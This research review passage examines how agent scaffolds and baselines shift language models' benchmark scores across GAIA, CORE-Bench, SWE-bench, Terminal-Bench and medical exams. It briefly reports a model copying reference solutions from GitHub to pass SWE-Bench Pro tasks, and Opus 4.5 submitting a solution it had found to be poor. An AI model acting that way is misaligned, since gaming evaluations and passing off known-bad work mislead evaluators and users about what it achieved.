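The second prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Without the spoiled runs, the spread at Level 1 shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the spreads for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points, and a statistical test over both levels also contradicted the predicted direction.

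The third hypothesis, that the planner-actor-rater scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1, held only in part. At Level 2, the scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for Anthropic's three models once Starace excluded the spoiled runs. The gains of 6 points for Gemini and 2 points for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. At Level 1, only Sonnet showed a clear gain, and only without the spoiled runs.

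The last prediction was that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. One of the ten combinations of model and level supported it, and only when the spoiled runs were included. Four contradicted it, but only 16 questions had attached documents. Haiku did badly on these questions, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so planning could not improve those scores. The data are therefore weak evidence for or against planning on file tasks.

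ReAct also had an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared a search tool and an editor, so some of the gain over ReAct could come from the tools. Comparing the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem, and there, adding a rater and repeated rounds had no consistent effect. Without the spoiled runs, Haiku scored 26 points higher at Level 2 with the rater, Gemini 11 points lower, and Opus and Sonnet about the same.

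The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Starace planned a test on questions with hidden answers but did not run it. He argues that memorised answers would not depend much on the scaffold, so contamination threatens the absolute scores, especially the top Level 1 scores of 84% to 85%, more than the differences between scaffolds.

Starace did not equalise token budgets but recorded how many tokens each system used. At Level 2, Opus averaged about 314,000 tokens per run with both ReAct and the planner-actor-rater scaffold, so higher token use does not explain its gain. The other four models used more tokens with ReAct, which made more tool calls and so resent its history more often. Despite the similar token counts, the Opus runs cost about $82 with ReAct and $155 with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, probably partly because ReAct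 could reuse more of its earlier text at a discount.

The developer's name alone is a poor guide to whether a model will benefit from working in a team, because results have varied between studies that used different tasks, scaffolds and model versions. Starace suggests that the benefit depends on the model family, since Anthropic's models gained from multiple agents and the others did not. But on Finance Agent, Kim and colleagues' centralised team raised the average score of Google's models from 28% to 74% and that of OpenAI's from 46.5% to 79%. In preliminary measurements by METR, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, the reverse of the pattern on GAIA.

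## How far do scores move between scaffolds, and why do studies disagree?

Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA and another's by up to 80 on ARC-AGI-3. Other studies that hold the model fixed find differences of a few points, or none distinguishable from chance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reported effect depends heavily on which scaffold a study uses as its baseline and whether it reports the average difference or the largest one.

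### Large differences

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, from coding to airline customer service. The team ran nine models 21,730 times in total, for about $40,000. On CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, they compared a specialist scaffold with a generalist one that uses the same set-up on every benchmark. The specialist scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, though it usually cost more.

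Some of these gaps are very large. Zhang and colleagues cite the leaderboard's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard team had tested models in CORE-Agent, a specialist scaffold with detailed instructions for this kind of task. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran four of Anthropic's models in Claude Code instead. The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and its leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* give the results:

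| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

The benchmark has 45 tasks, and each score comes from a single run. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in the other scaffold, which is far too many to be due to chance. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer in Claude Code, which could be due to chance.

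The team then checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand. The automatic grader had rejected some correct ones, for instance over tiny rounding differences, and one task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. After these corrections, the Claude Code score rose from 77.8% to 95.5%. About 18 of the 53 points between this score and CORE-Agent's 42.2% therefore come from the grading rather than the scaffold. The CORE-Agent score was not corrected in the same way, so the gap between two correctly graded runs is unknown.

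The gap for the same model is smaller on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard run by the company Morph and did not repeat the tests. The 9.5-point difference between scaffolds is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models within SEAL.

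Part of that 9.5-point gap may not reflect skill at repairing software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks. It also found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351. A scaffold with web access could therefore score higher by letting the model find the answers, although nobody has shown that this happened in the Opus 4.5 comparison.

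Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues read these figures as percentage points. Each figure is the largest gap Epoch AI found for that model, so a single bad scaffold in the comparison could account for both.

### Small differences

In February 2026, METR compared newer versions of popular coding products with its own general-purpose scaffolds. Some people doubt METR's results because it tests models in those scaffolds, and they expect the products to do better. METR's earlier tests had indicated that the products were probably no better. The new test compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half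 the time.

METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its own results and recalculating the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages do not show how large a difference the data could have missed, because a figure near 50% could come from either a narrow or a wide range of possible differences centred on zero.

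The transcripts suggest one reason why the products had no advantage. People normally use them interactively, while METR's tests run without a person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its plan too rigidly, and in one run it discovered at the last step that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway.

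In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. The largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points, so the study does not establish that the true differences are small.

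Vats and Golev also reduced the differences between the three scaffolds by giving them nearly the same system prompt, including the same four guides to tasks such as debugging. They wanted to isolate the effects of tools, context handling and retries, but a developer who installs one of these scaffolds also gets its original prompt.

The difference in token use was much larger. Including failed attempts, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. However, the Goose figure is only about 750 tokens per turn, against 26,000 in OpenCode. A scaffold that resends its history at every step would normally need far more than 750, so Goose's log may leave out the repeated text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. OpenHands and OpenCode, which report tokens in the same format, differ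 by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, with equal pass rates.

The largest of these experiments by number of tasks is the one in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which ran three models with publicly available weights in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of the repaired benchmark:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

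For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds was statistically significant, a 1.7-point lead for OpenCode over Pi. Inkling's scores varied more, by up to 7.5 points. In the paper's analysis, the task accounts for 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%.

### What 0.3% of the variance means

A share of 0.3% sounds negligible, but it is a share of the variation in individual runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. If a proportion p of runs succeed, the variance of the outcomes is p(1 − p). It is largest when half of them succeed, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To turn a share into percentage points, multiply it by this variance and take the square root:

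standard deviation = √(share × p(1 − p))

If half of all runs succeeded, a share of 0.29% for the scaffold would correspond to √(0.0029 × 0.25) = 0.027, or a standard deviation of 2.7 points between scaffolds. In fact about 94% of the runs in the experiment succeeded, so the variance was only 0.057 and the standard deviations are smaller:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | If 50% of runs succeeded | With the actual 94% |
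|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.65% | 8.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Scaffold | 0.29% | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 0.36% | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |

The model's share of the variance in outcomes is nine times the scaffold's, but the typical difference between models is only three times the typical difference between scaffolds, because typical differences scale with the square root of variance. A large effect on a benchmark score also accounts for only a small share of this variance. If one scaffold solves 60% of tasks and another solves 40%, a buyer would consider the difference enormous, yet it accounts for only 4% of the variance. Most of the rest comes from how hard each task is and from random variation between runs.

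The high success rate also leaves little room for scores to differ between scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of 22 points, versus 7.5 on the full set. GLM-5.3's score still hardly varied, at 43 or 44 tasks solved in every scaffold. The 0.3% figure comes from these three models on a benchmark they had nearly mastered, and it could be quite different on harder work.

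### A regression with the opposite result

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation in results than models do. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data on 18 models. Their first regression predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, with an adjusted R² (a measure of how much variation a regression explains) of 0.519. Adding a term for each model improved the fit, but adding a term for each scaffold instead improved it more.

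The weakness of this method is that most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so a scaffold used only on an easy benchmark would look good just because the tasks were easy. To avoid crediting scaffolds for easy tasks, Gundlach and colleagues entered the benchmarks into the regression first.

Even with this precaution, the regression's scaffold terms can fit the data more closely than its model terms can. The term for a scaffold that ran on a single benchmark only has to describe its performance there, while the term for a model has to describe its performance on every benchmark. If a model is good at coding and bad at browsing the web, one number cannot capture both.

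For example, the leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists four Anthropic models and one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. We can't use regression on these data to determine whether Claude Code is a good scaffold in general, suits Anthropic's models, or suits that benchmark. Separating these explanations would require running the same scaffolds with models from several developers on several benchmarks.

Two other choices affect the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues entered cost into the regression before the model terms, so where expensive models are also better, cost accounts for some of the differences between models. They also converted scores to a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 4% to 8% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. If weak models solve almost nothing in the generalist scaffold, the few tasks they do solve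 can strongly influence the result.

The regression is a better guide to value for money than to capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. This finding depends on which generalist scaffold they used as the baseline, but not on how the regression divides the credit.

### Weak and broken baselines

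The most informative contrast is between CORE-Bench and METR's experiment, because both tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. On CORE-Bench, the model scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. In METR's experiment, Claude Code had no clear advantage over ReAct. Since both used the same model and new scaffold, the baselines or the tasks probably explain the difference.

CORE-Agent may have lowered Opus 4.5's score. The leaderboard team suggests that the agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in ReAct would test this. A score near 78% would mean that the large gap came mostly from a poor baseline, not from anything special in Claude Code. A score near 42% would mean that Claude Code contains something these tasks require.

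Other baselines contain outright faults. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues tested five models in four scaffolds that accept any model. Pi, one of the four, sets no default time limit on shell commands, so the model never gets another turn if a command doesn't finish. This happened in 34 runs. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It did so 55 times, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of its edit command. Only one of those 55 runs scored above zero.

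One of their cases shows how much a small setting, the time limit on a command, can matter. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in both Pi and openJiuwen it started an image editor with a script that did not tell the program to close. In Pi, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout error. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that the program had already saved the image, and passed the task. Since Kimi passed in openJiuwen, its failure in Pi is weak evidence about whether it can edit images.

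Faults like these are common. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks and found that in about 40% of failed tasks the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that two of its three scaffolds would not install on some of the task images, which were repaired before the experiment began. Otherwise, the installation failures would have looked like a scaffold effect.

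An error can also inflate a scaffold's score. Kapoor and colleagues ran a specialist scaffold on TAU-bench, a test of customer service, but the scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. They discovered this after paying for the runs and excluded the results.

Researchers can test whether a fault in the baseline explains a gap in scores by fixing the fault and rerunning the comparison. If adding a time limit to Pi's shell closed most of the gap to openJiuwen, that one missing setting would account for most of it. Few studies do this, so published differences between scaffolds often reflect accidental defects as well as deliberate design.

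### Tasks, training and budgets

The best scaffold can change with the task even when nothing is broken. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing a new program, while Goose and OpenCode solved 38% each. On machine learning tasks, OpenHands was behind, at 44% against 56%. Each figure comes from only 16 runs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable, but gaps in opposite directions would offset each other in an overall average. Li and colleagues found that for four of their five models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. A study that uses only one benchmark cannot detect such changes.

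Training is another possible cause. Developers can train a model inside their own scaffold, and the model may become adapted to that scaffold's tools and formats. The leaderboard team offers this as a second explanation for Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench. The results across models partly fit this explanation. Both models of the 4.5 generation gained more from Claude Code than the two older models did, but Sonnet 4, one of the older two, still gained 13 points.

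Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Polar, a training method that runs reinforcement learning inside existing scaffolds. The same model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold built by the model's developer. One plausible reason is that the model had already learned to work in Qwen Code but was unfamiliar with Codex.

Models do not consistently do best in their developer's scaffold, as they should if this kind of training were decisive. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, alongside the four other scaffolds. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, it was 7.9 points behind OpenHands. Codex was never the best scaffold for Astra. METR's results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are also evidence against a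 large advantage from using the developer's scaffold, although METR notes that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might have made better use of Codex.

Unequal budgets can create a difference between scaffolds or hide one. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, then repeated the measurement with 32 million because it worried that Claude Code needed more. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, which is good evidence that the budget did not cause the tie between the scaffolds.

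Vats and Golev gave the three scaffolds different limits. All three had a 15-minute time limit, but Goose and OpenHands also had to stop after 40 turns. OpenCode had no turn limit, and between 12% and 29% of its runs went past 40 turns. Most of those runs failed anyway, according to Vats and Golev, so an equal cap probably wouldn't have changed the pass rates much.

More expensive runs don't necessarily score higher either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of tasks in Pi for $4.66 each, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness for $19.94 each. METR plots performance against tokens used, which is more informative than a single total because it shows whether a scaffold has stopped improving or would benefit from a larger budget.

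### Averages and extremes

Two studies can also measure the same effects and summarise them differently. The following are Li and colleagues' scores on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with averages calculated from them:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
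| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Average | 32.4% | 31.4% | 27.9% | 34.6% | 31.6% |

The choice of scaffold has little effect on average scores but can have a large effect on an individual model's score. On average, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 7 points, while the best and worst models differ by 47. For Claude Opus 5 alone, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 27 points. The average effect is small because scaffolds rank differently for different models. Pi, for example, is the best scaffold for Astra and the worst for Opus. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* emphasises averages, whereas Epoch AI and Zhang and colleagues emphasise the largest gaps for individual models.

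The choice of models matters just as much. In a study of only Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the models would differ by less than 2 points on average, so the scaffold would appear far more important than the model. Adding DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same scaffolds would reverse that conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ. The simplest scaffold had no retries, checks or compression of old context, while the most elaborate had all three and could also return to an earlier state after a mistake.

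*SWE-Bench Pro V2* did nearly the reverse, testing three finished scaffolds that people already use with three models, one of which, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the others. The other two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, differ by less than a point on average, about as little as the scaffolds do. Neither experiment measures how much scaffolds matter in general, because there is no agreed population of models and scaffolds to sample from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio of 7.8 is not universal.

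Someone using a very basic scaffold will probably gain more by improving it than by switching between leading models of similar strength. If the scaffold already works well, switching to another one may change little, as METR found.

### When rankings change

On Terminal-Bench 4, the order of the two strongest models depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trails it by 17.5 in DeepSeek Harness, 30.2 in Pi and 12.7 in openJiuwen. Similarly, on CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 9 points in CORE-Agent but trails it by 36 in Claude Code.

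Judging by Li and colleagues' logs, the reversal between OpenHands and Pi may have happened because Astra set its own time limits on shell commands. It did so for more than half of its commands in Pi, and so avoided the hangs that stopped other models. Astra could therefore benefit from a simple scaffold, while models that didn't set time limits needed the scaffold to set them.

Some of this variation could be chance, since repeated runs of the same system differ somewhat. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of investment banking work, the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2 points, and the models kept the same ranking in every run. But that benchmark grades each task on about 150 criteria, while Terminal-Bench 4 grades each task only as passed or failed. With 63 tasks and one counted run, each Terminal-Bench 4 score has a standard error of about 6 points.

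Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is within the range of chance, but its 19-task deficit in Pi is not. The gap between the models changes by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, about three times the standard error of that change. This is strong evidence that Pi suits Astra better than it suits Claude, but there is only weak evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands. Li and colleagues did not match all settings and budgets, so the result applies to the complete systems and does not identify which feature was responsible.

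Chance is a greater concern in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They compared each pair of their three models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the models' order changed in six of the nine comparisons. If the models were equally good, chance alone would change the order in 4.5 of the nine on average. Six reversals are therefore weak evidence that the scaffolds favour different models, particularly when most of the differences between the models are under 4 points.

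Other results suggest that scaffolds do affect scores, but unevenly across models and benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially between scaffolds on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks but stayed largely the same on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On ScienceAgentBench, which involves data analysis, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

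Some models also do best in the same scaffold across different kinds of work. Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen on all three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over its next-best scaffold. On each benchmark, the lead remained when they removed the three tasks that contributed most to it. Connection errors in other scaffolds may explain some of the lead, since they cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4. But openJiuwen also let Kimi continue after an interrupted reply and gave it separate tools for writing and editing files, which helped it avoid the incomplete edit commands that had ended many of its runs in OpenHands.

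## Do better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Scaffolds partly make up for things models can't yet do well by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed less scaffolding because it set its own time limits on commands. If developers train more such behaviors into their models, much of the surrounding software could become redundant. A small part will remain, because a model only returns text and other software has to run its commands and store the results. It is unclear whether the rest, such as worked examples, votes, planners and checks, will still be worth having.

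### Medprompt on GPT-4 and on o1-preview

Medprompt, a pipeline for multiple-choice exam questions, shows how training can replace parts of a scaffold. Nori, Lee and colleagues built it at Microsoft and describe its three parts in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). For each exam question, the software finds similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt as examples, along with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote in advance. GPT-4 then answers the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software returns the most common answer. Shuffling the options offsets the model's slight bias towards certain positions.

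Medprompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, by 9 points to just over 90%. It beat Med-PaLM 2, a model with special medical training. Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset until the final test to check that they had not overfitted the pipeline to the benchmarks. GPT-4 did slightly better on these questions than on the others.

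In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it a plain prompt without examples. It scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, and cost less to run. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because o1-preview also outscored GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, by 98.2% to 92.7%, on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended.

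The researchers then tried Medprompt's parts on o1-preview. Adding five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples slightly lowered scores on average across the benchmarks. Voting over several answers still raised the score on every benchmark. Telling the model to take its time also helped, because it then reasoned longer. Training had therefore made the worked examples unnecessary, but o1-preview's answers still varied randomly between attempts, and voting reduces that variation.

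These tests on a single model are better evidence than the rise from 90.2% to 96.0%, because o1-preview may differ from GPT-4 Turbo in ways other than its reasoning training. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt also still scored slightly higher than o1-preview on one test of clinical knowledge, 95.8% to 93.6%.

### Smaller gaps on SWE-bench Verified

Software repair seems to show the same trend. In scores that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range appears to have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4.4.

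However, the later range mixes two models. The 73.2% belongs to Opus 4, which scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, so its scores differed by at least 5.6 points. The earlier range may also mix two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lowest score is dated June 2024, while the other entries that specify a version use the October one. Without that lowest score, the range would be 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the later one.

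A steadier comparison uses the same minimal scaffold as the baseline each time. The survey lists three Claude models both in mini-SWE-agent and in Anthropic's own scaffold:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

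The gain in points fell by more than half. The share of failures fixed (last column, calculated from the two scores) fell much less, because a model that already solves 77% of the tasks has fewer failures left to fix. This could explain most of the narrowing in this series. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's runs may have used different reasoning settings or more attempts. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 2.0 points from its developer's scaffold, which is equal to 8% of its failures.

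*Beyond the Model* (2026) also compares other scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and finds smaller gains over it for stronger models. It reports a similar pattern in controlled runs on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In the minimal scaffold, stronger Qwen models took fewer but more useful steps, which suggests these models needed less guidance from the software.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with more room for improvement, strong models' scores still vary widely across scaffolds. Guo and colleagues list scores from 59.4% to 80.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 58.0% to 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 33.9% to 49.6% for the older GPT-5. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median range is 13.6 points. These results are evidence against the idea that the effect of scaffolds has nearly disappeared, but they do not show that it is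 growing, because they are public leaderboard entries with different prompts and budgets, and models with more entries tend to have wider ranges.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR compared the effect of post-training with that of scaffolding on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and questions that required web browsing. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens. METR built four versions of its scaffold:

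- The basic version let the model reason and run commands in a simple text format.
- The chat version used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- A larger version added tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images, among other things.
- The most elaborate version generated eight possible actions at each step and chose one with a rating model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

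In the basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks without post-training, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR's scaffold improvements then raised the score to 38%. The 30% and 38% scores each had a margin of error of about six points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The gain from post-training was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold.

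METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high. It had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for the agents of the time and dropped some kinds of task on which an early test agent never succeeded. A wider mix of difficulties might have shown smaller differences. METR had also spent only a day or two adapting the prompt for the pretrained-only model, so better prompting might have raised the 5% and reduced the apparent gain from post-training.

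Other limitations could make the estimates too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI might have done less training and left more room for improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and did not try many obvious techniques, such as training the model that proposes actions on human demonstrations. METR concluded that large gains seemed hard to get once a model had good post-training, but expected substantial room for improvement.

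In the experiment, GPT-4 made much better use of a simple loop after post-training. Every score came from a model inside a scaffold, so the experiment doesn't show that training can replace one. METR also ran two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, so a more elaborate design didn't guarantee a better score.

### Why new scaffolds remain worth building

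A new ability can also make a new kind of scaffold useful. Chain-of-thought prompts at first helped only large models, and a scaffold that preserves private reasoning between turns is useful only for models that produce such reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of scaffold still changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort.

Stronger models may rely on the scaffold less for instructions and more for accurate information. Li and colleagues examined 192 failure signals, such as error messages, mostly by comparing runs of the same model on the same task in OpenHands and Pi. In 180 cases, the model itself initiated the response, usually by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted repair, but it could do so only when the scaffold returned a usable error.

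Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold, which may be one reason Claude Opus 4.5 did so well on CORE-Bench with Claude Code. Li and colleagues cite research in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold performed much worse when their tools changed, while training that accounted for the scaffold helped in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. So a model can learn a skill that a scaffold once provided and still perform best with the tools it trained on.

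In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), turning off a Qwen model's private reasoning lowered its score on a set of hard tasks by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but raised it by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. The larger scaffolds may have provided some of the structure that the model otherwise supplied through reasoning. The paper also finds that changing the scaffold usually alters about as many outcomes as running the same system again, so this one result needs repeating.

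### Letting software search for a scaffold

Better models can also help design the scaffold. In an automated search, a program or another model changes an existing scaffold, runs the new version on some tasks, and uses the results to decide what to change next. Guo and colleagues describe Meta-Harness, which searches over scaffold configurations in this way. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

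| Scaffold | Score | Median input tokens per attempt | Attempts that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 755,000 | 7.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 619,000 | 18.2% |
| Mux | 66.5% | 213,000 | 10.3% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 79,000 | 18.2% |

Meta-Harness beat Terminus 2 by 13.5 points but used nearly ten times as many input tokens. The comparison with Terminus-KIRA is fairer because its token use was closer to Meta-Harness's. Meta-Harness led Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points, or about eight more successes in 445 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

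The leaderboard also doesn't show how well the result would transfer. A search tries many designs and keeps the best one, which may have won partly because it happened to suit the tasks used for choosing. *Doc2Harness* (2026) notes that such gains on ordinary benchmarks may also come simply from allowing more search at test time. A convincing test would run the search on one set of tasks, freeze the resulting scaffold, and compare it on new tasks with a hand-built scaffold that has the same budget.

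In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler method of choosing among existing scaffolds. They used some tasks to pick the best of seven scaffolds for each of ten models, then measured the choices on other tasks. Picking a scaffold for each model instead of one for all models raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. It changed the average score, which gives credit for partial work, by at most 0.14 points. This is good evidence that matching a scaffold to a model has a small benefit, but the study did not test whether software can invent a better scaffold.

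### Do weaker models depend more on the scaffold?

Yao and colleagues also measured how much each model's score varied across the seven scaffolds. Their 274 general tasks include preparing reports, repairing software and recovering failed systems. Each task has several parts that earn separate credit, and a run that breaks a safety rule scores zero. These are the results for six of the ten models:

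| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across scaffolds | Gap between best and worst full-completion rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.0 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 |

Models with higher average scores tended to vary less. The rank correlation across all ten models was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every stronger model varied less than every weaker one. It was still −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, the most extreme case.

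A weaker model such as Qwen may depend heavily on its scaffold partly because it tries to call tools the scaffold doesn't have. Goose provides a command line and a tool for reading images, but no separate tool for reading text files. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried to call unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Other models used the command line instead. Qwen averaged 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool.

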